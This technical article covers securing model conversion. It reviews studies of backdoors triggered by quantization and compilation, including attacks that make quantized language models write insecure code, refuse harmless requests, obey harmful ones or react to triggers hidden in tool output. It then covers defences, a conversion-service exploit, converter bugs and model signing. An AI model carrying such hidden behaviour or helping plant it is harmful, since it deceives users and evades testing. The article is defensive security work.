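Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024) showed in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* that quantization can bring out a hidden backdoor in a language model. They targeted three simple methods, LLM.int8(), NF4 and FP4, which scale each block of weights and round every weight to the nearest value on a fixed list. Users often apply these methods themselves when they load a model.

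A year later, *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) extended the attack to GGUF's "k-quants", which are harder to target. These methods adjust the scale for each group of weights to reduce rounding error, so changing one weight can affect how others are rounded. It is impractical for the attacker to calculate exactly how far each weight can move without changing the quantized model, but approximate limits were enough for the attack to work.

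Both studies tested three kinds of harm: writing insecure code, refusing harmless requests and mentioning McDonald's in unrelated answers. For the 2024 study, the table shows the quantization method with the largest effect on each model:

| Study | Model and quantization | Measure | Unaltered model | Attacked model, full precision | Attacked model, quantized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | StarCoder-3B, LLM.int8() | Secure code | 70.5% | 82.6% | 2.8% |
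| 2024 | Phi-2, FP4 | Secure code | 78.2% | 98.0% | 17.9% |
| 2024 | Gemma-2B, FP4 | Refusals | 0.2% | 0.7% | 39.1% |
| 2024 | Gemma-2B, FP4 | Mentions of McDonald's | 0% | 0.1% | 74.7% |
| 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B, GGUF 4-bit | Secure code | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
| 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B, GGUF 4-bit | Refusals | 0.7% | 1.4% | 24.2% |
| 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B, GGUF 4-bit | Mentions of McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% |

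In these coding tests, the attacked models looked safer than the unaltered ones at full precision, which could attract careful users. The 2024 code tests covered only four types of Python flaw, which the researchers had trained the models to write or avoid, so the percentages do not describe code in general.

General ability often changed little. Llama's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, stayed within half a point of the original at full precision. But Gemma's fell from 41.8% to 36.0% in the McDonald's attack, a drop that an attentive user might notice.

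Egashira and colleagues also made Llama models that targeted nine GGUF types at once, so an attacker does not have to guess which type people will choose. The largest gaps between the full-precision and quantized versions were 88.7 percentage points for secure code, 85.0 for mentions of McDonald's and 30.1 for refusals.

They also attacked four small models trained to refuse harmful requests. At full precision, the altered models complied with 0% to 14.7% of these requests, rates similar to or lower than those of the originals. After 4-bit GGUF quantization, they complied with 75% to 93.7%.

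The attack transferred unevenly to other methods. With GPTQ, which uses sample data to choose the rounded weights, the share of secure code fell from 96.0% to 42.6%, but only 1.1% of answers mentioned McDonald's. The researchers had not adapted the attack to GPTQ, so this is only weak evidence that GPTQ is safer.

A quantization-triggered backdoor can also require a particular input. *AGENTQ* (2026) tested models that use tools, placing the trigger in the text a tool returned. With one quantized model, the attack worked in all 30 attempts. It never worked when the tool's text did not contain the trigger or when the model ran at 16-bit precision. Testing the quantized version would reveal the McDonald's backdoor quickly, but it could miss this one unless the tests included the trigger.

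In another *AGENTQ* test, two versions of a model ran from the same weights file and differed only in a runtime setting. The 16-bit version behaved normally, while the 4-bit version carried out the attack. Checking the file's hash could not distinguish them, because the server quantized the weights as it loaded them.

### Defences for quantized models

One defence is to add small random noise to the weights before quantizing them. This pushes some weights into a different rounding interval, so the result no longer matches the version the attacker prepared. Egashira and colleagues tested noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 on Phi-2, and the share of the quantized model's code that was secure rose from 18.5% to 97.5%.

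The amount of noise matters. A tenth as much noise raised the rate only to 32.6%, while ten times as much cut the quantized model's score on a coding benchmark from 43.6% to 13.8%. The best amount also varies between models. In the GGUF study, noise of 0.0001 was enough for Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.001 began to damage the model. A defender who doesn't know whether a model has a backdoor can't easily tell when the noise has removed it.

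*ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) proposes a correction that does not require knowledge of the attack. The method runs 50 harmless prompts through the quantized model and compares each layer's output with what the full-precision layer would produce from the same input. It then stores a small correction for the main differences and applies it whenever the quantized model runs.

In tests on four language models against three attacks of the type Egashira and colleagues developed, the full correction reduced the attacks' success rate to below 4% in most cases and to 11.3% in the worst case. Suitable noise and QuantGuard, a defence that adjusts how weights are rounded, often did about as well but reduced the models' general ability more.

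The gap was much larger for a newer attack that uses a few extreme weights to distort the rounding of others. It succeeded 68.2% of the time without a defence, 58.7% with noise and 69.4% with QuantGuard. ReQOR reduced the success rate to 6.9% with a small correction and 0.3% with the full one.

The full correction uses about 30% of the memory that quantization saves. It increased the models' average size from 2.81 to 4.90 gibibytes, compared with 9.74 for the full-precision versions. With the small correction, the average size was 2.90 gibibytes.

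ReQOR assumes that the full-precision model is harmless and is designed to make the quantized model behave like it. It would therefore preserve an ordinary backdoor in the original weights. Seo and colleagues did not test GGUF. They also did not test attacks designed to evade ReQOR, so their results do not show that it would stop an attacker who knew about it.

### Malicious compilers

A compiler can add a backdoor to a model that has none. In the ImpNet attack, a malicious compiler inserts a hidden branch while translating the model's graph. The training data, original weights and source code are clean. The compiled model keeps its normal accuracy and misbehaves only when the input contains a very specific pattern.

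Someone testing the compiled model is very unlikely to find that trigger pattern by chance. According to Childress and colleagues, finding it requires reverse-engineering the machine code. A team could compare the graph before and after each stage of compilation, but a malicious compiler might report a clean graph and insert the branch later. It would be better to compare the compiled program with one from an independent compiler, although the two would also differ for harmless reasons.

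### Backdoors from ordinary compilers

Chen and colleagues showed that an attacker can succeed even with unmodified compilers. They used PyTorch's compiler, Apache TVM and ONNX Runtime, which combine and reorder calculations to make them faster. This slightly changes the rounding. In tests on three normal models, the outputs changed by less than one millionth, and the compiled models gave the same labels as the originals for all 100 sample pictures.

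A tiny difference can still matter at a threshold. If the input to a ReLU operator is just below zero in the original model and just above zero in the compiled one, only the compiled model passes it on, and later layers can magnify the difference. Chen and colleagues made models in which this happened reliably only when an image contained their trigger.

Before compilation, the trigger worked no better than guessing. After compilation, it worked on 96.6% to 100% of pictures across the six models, three compilers and two types of hardware. On normal pictures, the compiled models' predictions matched the originals' at least 99.9% of the time. The attack reduced accuracy on normal pictures by up to about three percentage points compared with clean models. It also worked 99% of the time on two language models that classify text.

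Four backdoor detectors gave the uncompiled models scores similar to clean models' scores, although they picked up signs of BELT. The researchers did not run the detectors on the compiled versions. Compilation usually removes the functions for calculating gradients, which some detectors need.

The same study looked for accidental cases in 100 of the most downloaded image models on Hugging Face. In 31, the researchers found a pattern that made the original and compiled versions disagree at least 80% of the time, even with the rest of the picture randomised. They call these patterns "natural triggers", a name that makes them sound more dangerous than the evidence shows. The researchers searched for pictures on which a model's two highest scores were almost equal, so that a tiny change could reverse their order. The patterns were also fairly large, and the study does not show that an attacker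 could use them to choose any label.

Further training weakened the deliberate backdoors but did not fully remove them. In the three models tested, their success rate fell from about 100% to 24.4%, 18.4% and 4.8%, compared with about 10%, 10% and 1% for clean models. This defence also requires labelled data and considerable computing power.

Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check a program, does not yet solve the problem. The compiler makes no logical error here, and Chen and colleagues explain that existing verification tools for these compilers mainly look for such errors and cover a limited set of changes.

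A model that passes security tests in one compiled version can still have a working backdoor in another. Chen and colleagues made a model whose backdoor worked 99.8% of the time with PyTorch's compiler on a GPU, but about 11% of the time, close to guessing, in the other five combinations of compiler and hardware. A team that tested the model on a laptop's processor and then deployed it on a GPU could miss the attack even if its tests included the trigger.

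## Isolating, testing and signing a conversion

Converting a pickle file means opening it first, so a malicious checkpoint can attack the machine doing the conversion.

In their 2023 audit of Safetensors, Dahlgren and colleagues found that Hugging Face's own script for converting PyTorch files loaded checkpoints without `weights_only`, so a malicious checkpoint could run any code. The script's documentation said that nobody could put code in the new file, but it did not warn users about opening the original. The auditors could not rate the flaw's severity because they didn't know whether Hugging Face ran the script on its own site. In response, Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation prompt.

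HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* (2024) reports that the script powered Hugging Face's automatic conversion service, described earlier, in early 2024. The new prompt appeared only when someone ran the script by hand. HiddenLayer submitted a checkpoint containing code that ran inside the service and contacted an outside server. The service also held the access token that its bot used to send pull requests. Anyone who stole the token could have used the bot's trusted name to propose changes to any repository.

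The service had one check, which rejected a conversion if the old and new files differed in size by more than 1%. But the checkpoint's code ran before the check and could disable it. In an imitation of the service, HiddenLayer also found that changes made by one job affected later ones, so a single malicious checkpoint might have tampered with other people's models. HiddenLayer says it did not take the token. It warned Hugging Face before publishing and presented no evidence that anyone had misused the service.

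### A disposable machine for the conversion

A team can avoid most of these problems by converting each untrusted checkpoint on its own virtual machine and deleting the machine afterwards, so that hostile code can't remain and affect the next conversion. The machine should have limits on memory and running time. It should also have no passwords, access keys or network connection, so another machine has to download the checkpoint and pass it on.

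The team should still load the checkpoint with `weights_only` on. The restricted loader makes an attack less likely, and the isolation limits the damage if the loader has a flaw.

A file converted in isolation still can't be trusted, because code that ran during loading could have changed the weights or written a malformed file to attack the next loader. The team should copy out only the file it expects and examine it on a second, clean machine. It should not rely on the first machine's report that all checks passed, because hostile code could have written that report too.

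Exporting to ONNX runs the model's Python class, so a class from an untrusted source needs the same isolation. If the team wrote the class or got it from a trusted library, the disposable machine can convert the pickle file to Safetensors, and the clean machine can then load those weights into the class and export the graph.

### How converters fail

A conversion can also go wrong without an attacker. In *Interoperability in Deep Learning* (2024), Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues studied failures in the programs that convert PyTorch and TensorFlow models to ONNX. For each converter, they randomly chose 100 closed GitHub bug reports from those with enough detail to analyse.

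Of the 200 failures, 112 (56%) were crashes and 65 (33%) produced a valid model file that computed something different from the original. The rest were mostly failed installations, slow conversions and reports without a clear symptom. About three-quarters of the failures (148) occurred in node conversion, the stage that replaces each of the framework's operations with ONNX operators. This often takes more than swapping names. For example, one PyTorch operation finds both the largest number in each row and its position, but ONNX needs two operators for this.

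These figures describe reported bugs, so they don't mean that a third of conversions give wrong models. They may also understate the share of wrong models, because users are less likely to notice a slightly wrong answer than a crash.

To estimate how often conversions fail, Jajal and colleagues also converted real models from Hugging Face and artificial ones generated by a program. About 1% of the real models and 9% of the artificial ones gave different outputs after conversion. Many of the artificial models never loaded, and of the 1,244 that did, 320 (26%) gave different outputs. But the test counted any difference of 0.0000001 or more. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers between 1 and 2 are slightly further apart than that, so a single harmless rounding step could count as a mismatch.

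Of the 320 mismatched models, 312 contained a sequence of operators that never appeared in the correct ones, though no single operator explained the mismatches. The converters' own test suites included very few of the sequences found in the mismatched models. A team with an unusual model structure should therefore test its conversion more thoroughly. Success with a similar model is also weak evidence that a conversion will work. In one test of models that all used the T5 structure, 183 converted correctly and more than 100 failed at some stage.

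A team may want to change a model when its conversion crashes. In *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (2026), the exporter did not support an operator in one model's attention layers. The researchers stopped rather than substitute a more common kind of attention, because they would then have been testing a different model.

### Comparing the outputs

The usual way to catch a wrong model is to give the original and the converted version the same inputs and compare every output number. Let b be a number from the original and a the matching number from the converted model. The pair passes if:

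|a − b| ≤ atol + rtol·|b|

The absolute tolerance, atol, is a fixed allowance that matters most when b is close to zero. The relative tolerance, rtol, allows larger differences for larger numbers. With atol = 0.00001 and rtol = 0.001, an output of 0 may change by only 0.00001, while an output of 100 may change by about 0.1.

Suppose the picture classifier produces these scores for one image (the other seven categories score much lower):

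| Category | Original, b | Converted, a | Difference | Allowed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2.0010 | 2.0000 | 0.0010 | 0.002011 |
| Dog | 2.0000 | 2.0012 | 0.0012 | 0.002010 |
| Ship | −1.5000 | −1.4995 | 0.0005 | 0.001510 |

Every score passes, but the original model's answer is "cat" and the converted model's is "dog".

This can happen only when the original model's top scores are close. In the worst case, the top score falls by its full allowance and another score rises by its own, so the answer cannot change if the original gap between them is larger than their combined allowances. Here the allowances for cat and dog add up to about 0.004, and the gap is 0.001. A team should compare the chosen categories as well as the scores, especially for inputs with small gaps.

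A converted model can also fail the test without changing any answers. UAVBench describes rewriting part of another model so that it could be exported. The exported version made the same choice as the original on all ten trial questions, but its probabilities differed by more than the tolerance check allowed. Ten questions are too few to show that the difference was harmless.

There is no standard tolerance. Jajal and colleagues found tools using tolerances from 0.0000001 to 0.001. The developers of the helicopter models described earlier calculated how much error each requirement allowed, which is better than copying a default.

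The choice of test inputs matters as much as the tolerance. The inputs should include real examples, different batch sizes and cases that take each branch in the model's code. *AIPC* (2026), which uses AI agents to deploy PyTorch models, lists other faults to look for, including outputs that are all zero, tensors in the wrong order and NaN values. NaN needs particular care because checking whether it is larger or smaller than any number returns "false", so a script that rejects a model only when the difference exceeds the tolerance will accept NaN.

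### Changed answers with the same accuracy

Many teams check a converted model by measuring its accuracy again. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (Rane, 2026) tested how much this check can miss. The study converted four image models and one text model with ONNX Runtime, TensorRT, ExecuTorch and LiteRT (Google's software for running models on phones and other devices). It compared each converted model's answers with the original's on 7,854 images or 1,938 sentences.

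All 34 conversions that kept full 32-bit precision gave the same answers as the original models on every input. This result is more reassuring than the older bug reports, but it covers only five well-known models.

The results were worse when the converters also quantized the weights and calculations to 8-bit integers. Some of these conversions failed obviously, and one cut a model's accuracy by 84 percentage points. Four conversions of image models kept accuracy within one point of the original but still changed many answers:

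| Model | Converter | Change in accuracy, percentage points | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ONNX Runtime | −0.15 | 4.07% |
| ResNet-50 | ExecuTorch | −0.48 | 2.48% |
| ResNet-50 | LiteRT | −0.42 | 2.42% |
| DeiT tiny | LiteRT | −0.06 | 3.65% |

In the first row, about 320 answers changed. The conversion corrected 102 of the original model's mistakes and introduced 114 new ones, a net increase of only 12. The other 100 or so changes replaced one wrong answer with another. In a typical case from LiteRT, the original model gave a picture a 14% probability of showing a golden retriever and a 12% probability of showing a cocker spaniel. The converted model gave the retriever 12% and the spaniel 16%.

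Rane proposes a quick test for such changes. Before converting, the team finds the 200 inputs on which the original model's two highest probabilities are closest, then checks whether the converted model gives the same answers on them. This test flagged all 46 conversions that had changed at least 0.5% of answers in the full test. With 200 random inputs, the same rule caught 95% of the image conversions that had changed that many answers and 67% of the text ones.

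The test is useful for finding rounding problems, but it raises an alarm if even one answer changes. Quantizing a model will probably change some answers, so the team must decide how many changes it can accept. The test is also unlikely to find a deliberate backdoor, because the 200 inputs would have to include the trigger.

### Testing the exact file

Accuracy and safety tests on a model do not fully apply to its quantized copies, and tests on one copy do not fully apply to another. Many 8-bit methods use sample inputs to choose how to round. When Rane repeated the ONNX Runtime conversion of ResNet-50 with different samples, the two copies disagreed on 3.44% of images. A team that tests one copy and then reruns the converter for release may therefore ship an untested model.

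Small changes can matter more in a language model. The model adds each token it generates to its input, so one different token can change the rest of the answer, including whether the model refuses a harmful request. Repeating the safety tests may also reveal some of the quantization and compiler backdoors described in the previous section.

The tests should use the same runtime, settings and type of hardware as the server. TensorRT's default 32-bit build allows faster, less precise arithmetic, which changed nine answers from one of Rane's models. Two of the five converter defects Rane found appeared only when the runtime tried to load a file that had exported without an error.

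The surrounding code needs testing too. One LiteRT method returns 8-bit codes that the program must scale back into ordinary numbers, and a program that skips this step will misread the output.

### Hashing and signing the approved model

After testing a file, the team can compare hashes to confirm that the server receives the same file. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash under a standard method such as SHA-256.

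A hash does not show who produced a file, so the team also needs a digital signature. The signer creates signatures with a private key and publishes a matching public key, which can only check them.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a model-signing specification called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The signing program calculates a hash for every file in the model's folder, including the configuration and tokenizer. It lists the file names and hashes in a manifest, signs the manifest and saves the result as a separate file. The model files stay unchanged, so the method works with any format.

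To verify the model, the server first checks that the signature is valid and comes from the expected signer. It then hashes the files on its own disk and compares the hashes with those in the manifest. If any hash differs, the model fails verification.

Signing one manifest that covers all the files is safer than signing each file separately. With separate signatures, an attacker could combine new weights with an old chat template, and both would pass verification. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, recommends verifying the model immediately before loading it, because someone could change a file after an earlier check.

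The signer can use an ordinary key or certificate, but must keep the private key secret for as long as people rely on it. OpenSSF recommends Sigstore, a free signing system with no long-term key to protect. The signer logs in through a provider such as Google or GitHub and receives a short-lived certificate. According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the system also records each signature in a public log that nobody can edit, so signers can check it for signatures they did not make.

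When a team converts a model, the bytes change, so the publisher's signature no longer matches. CoSAI says that whoever quantizes or otherwise alters a model should sign the result. The team should also record the original file's hash and the converter's version and settings, so that someone can later trace the deployed file to its source.

### Who signs models now

The first stable version of the signing software appeared in April 2025. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. IBM's *Signature verification* explains how to check its Granite models but calls the feature experimental.

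In OpenSSF's interview *Signing the Future* (July 2026), project leader Mihai Maruseac said that Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, had also worked with the project. Kaggle's software creates a signature when someone uploads a model, and the site then verifies it. Maruseac hopes that PyTorch and similar libraries will eventually refuse to load a model with a bad signature. Until then, users must check signatures themselves or rely on the site.

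The next major version should put several signed statements in one file. A team could use one of these statements to publish that its converted file is a quantized copy of the original model. The developers had not chosen a format when Maruseac spoke.

Requiring signatures may increase adoption more than better signing tools would. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), which included Hugging Face, found that signing requirements increased the number of signatures, while dedicated tools improved their quality.

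### Hashes supplied by an attacker

A hash protects against an attacker only if the expected value comes from somewhere the attacker does not control. `onnx.hub.load()`, a function in ONNX's Python library, downloaded models from GitHub and checked each one against a SHA-256 hash, but it took that hash from a manifest in the same repository as the model. Corgea's *ONNX Untrusted Model Repository Warnings Suppressed by silent=True in onnx.hub.load()* explains that an attacker who owned the repository could therefore make a malicious model pass the check by putting its hash in the manifest.

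The function normally warned users about unofficial repositories and asked whether to continue. But if a program set `silent=True`, perhaps to keep an automated job from stopping, the function skipped both the warning and the question. NVD lists this flaw as CVE-2026-28500, affecting ONNX versions up to 1.20.1. No fix existed when the entry appeared in March 2026, but the developers later removed the feature.

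The flaw allowed an untrusted model to load without a warning, but did not by itself allow an ONNX graph to run code. NVD's example, the theft of private files, requires a second flaw in how the library handles files, such as the link flaws described earlier.

A hash in the same repository as the model can detect a damaged download. To detect an attack, the team should get the hash through a separate trusted channel or check a signature against a signer it has already chosen. If the team accepts any valid signature, an attacker can sign a malicious model with their own key.

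### What a signature leaves unproved

A valid signature shows that a particular signer approved these exact files, but not that the model is harmless. A publisher can sign a backdoored model, and an attacker who breaks into the publisher's systems before signing can get a malicious model signed as genuine. CoSAI acknowledges that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. A signer can attach test results, but the signature proves only who reported them.

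Signing eliminates the risk of a hosting site altering a model only for users who verify the signature against the right signer, though CoSAI says it eliminates this risk "completely". A site could also supply an older version with a known problem, and that version's signature would still be valid. A server should therefore keep a list of the exact versions it may run.

### The full procedure

The following order suits a team that wants to deploy an unfamiliar PyTorch checkpoint as ONNX. For GGUF, the team would convert the weights in step 6 instead of exporting a graph, and replace the graph checks in step 7 with a review of the metadata and chat template.

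1. **Receive the files without opening them.** Download one exact version and record its source and hash. Verify the publisher's signature if there is one. If the publisher offers Safetensors, take that and leave the pickle file behind.
2. **Inspect what came with the model.** Scan the checkpoint, list its pickle instructions without running them, and read any settings, templates and Python code.
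3. **Convert the weights in isolation.** On a disposable machine without secrets or a network connection, load the checkpoint with `weights_only` on and save only the tensors as Safetensors. If the loader refuses the file, find out which name it rejected before allowing anything more.
4. **Copy out the Safetensors file and delete the machine.** Treat the file as untrusted.
5. **Check the weights on a clean machine.** Use an up-to-date Safetensors loader and compare the tensor names, shapes and number types with those the trusted model class expects. Look for NaN and infinite values.
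6. **Build the deployment file.** Load the weights into the trusted class, export the graph and quantize it if necessary. Keep this exact file for all the remaining steps.
7. **Examine the graph.** Run the ONNX checker, reject unapproved custom operators and make sure that any external weights file is inside the model's folder. Compare the graph with a trusted reference if one exists.
8. **Compare it with the original.** Run both versions on the same inputs, including those with nearly tied scores. Check the tolerances and the final answers.
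9. **Repeat the accuracy and safety tests.** Use the server's runtime, settings, surrounding code and type of hardware.
10. **Approve and sign.** Put the model and its reviewed settings in one folder, sign the manifest and add its hash to the list of approved versions. Store the original checkpoint away from the server in case the team needs to train the model again.
11. **Restrict the server.** Before each load, the server should verify the team's signature, check the approved list and load from storage that other programs cannot change. It should have an ONNX runtime in a sandbox and no code for opening pickle files. If a file fails any check or arrives in another format, the server should refuse it and never try a different loader.
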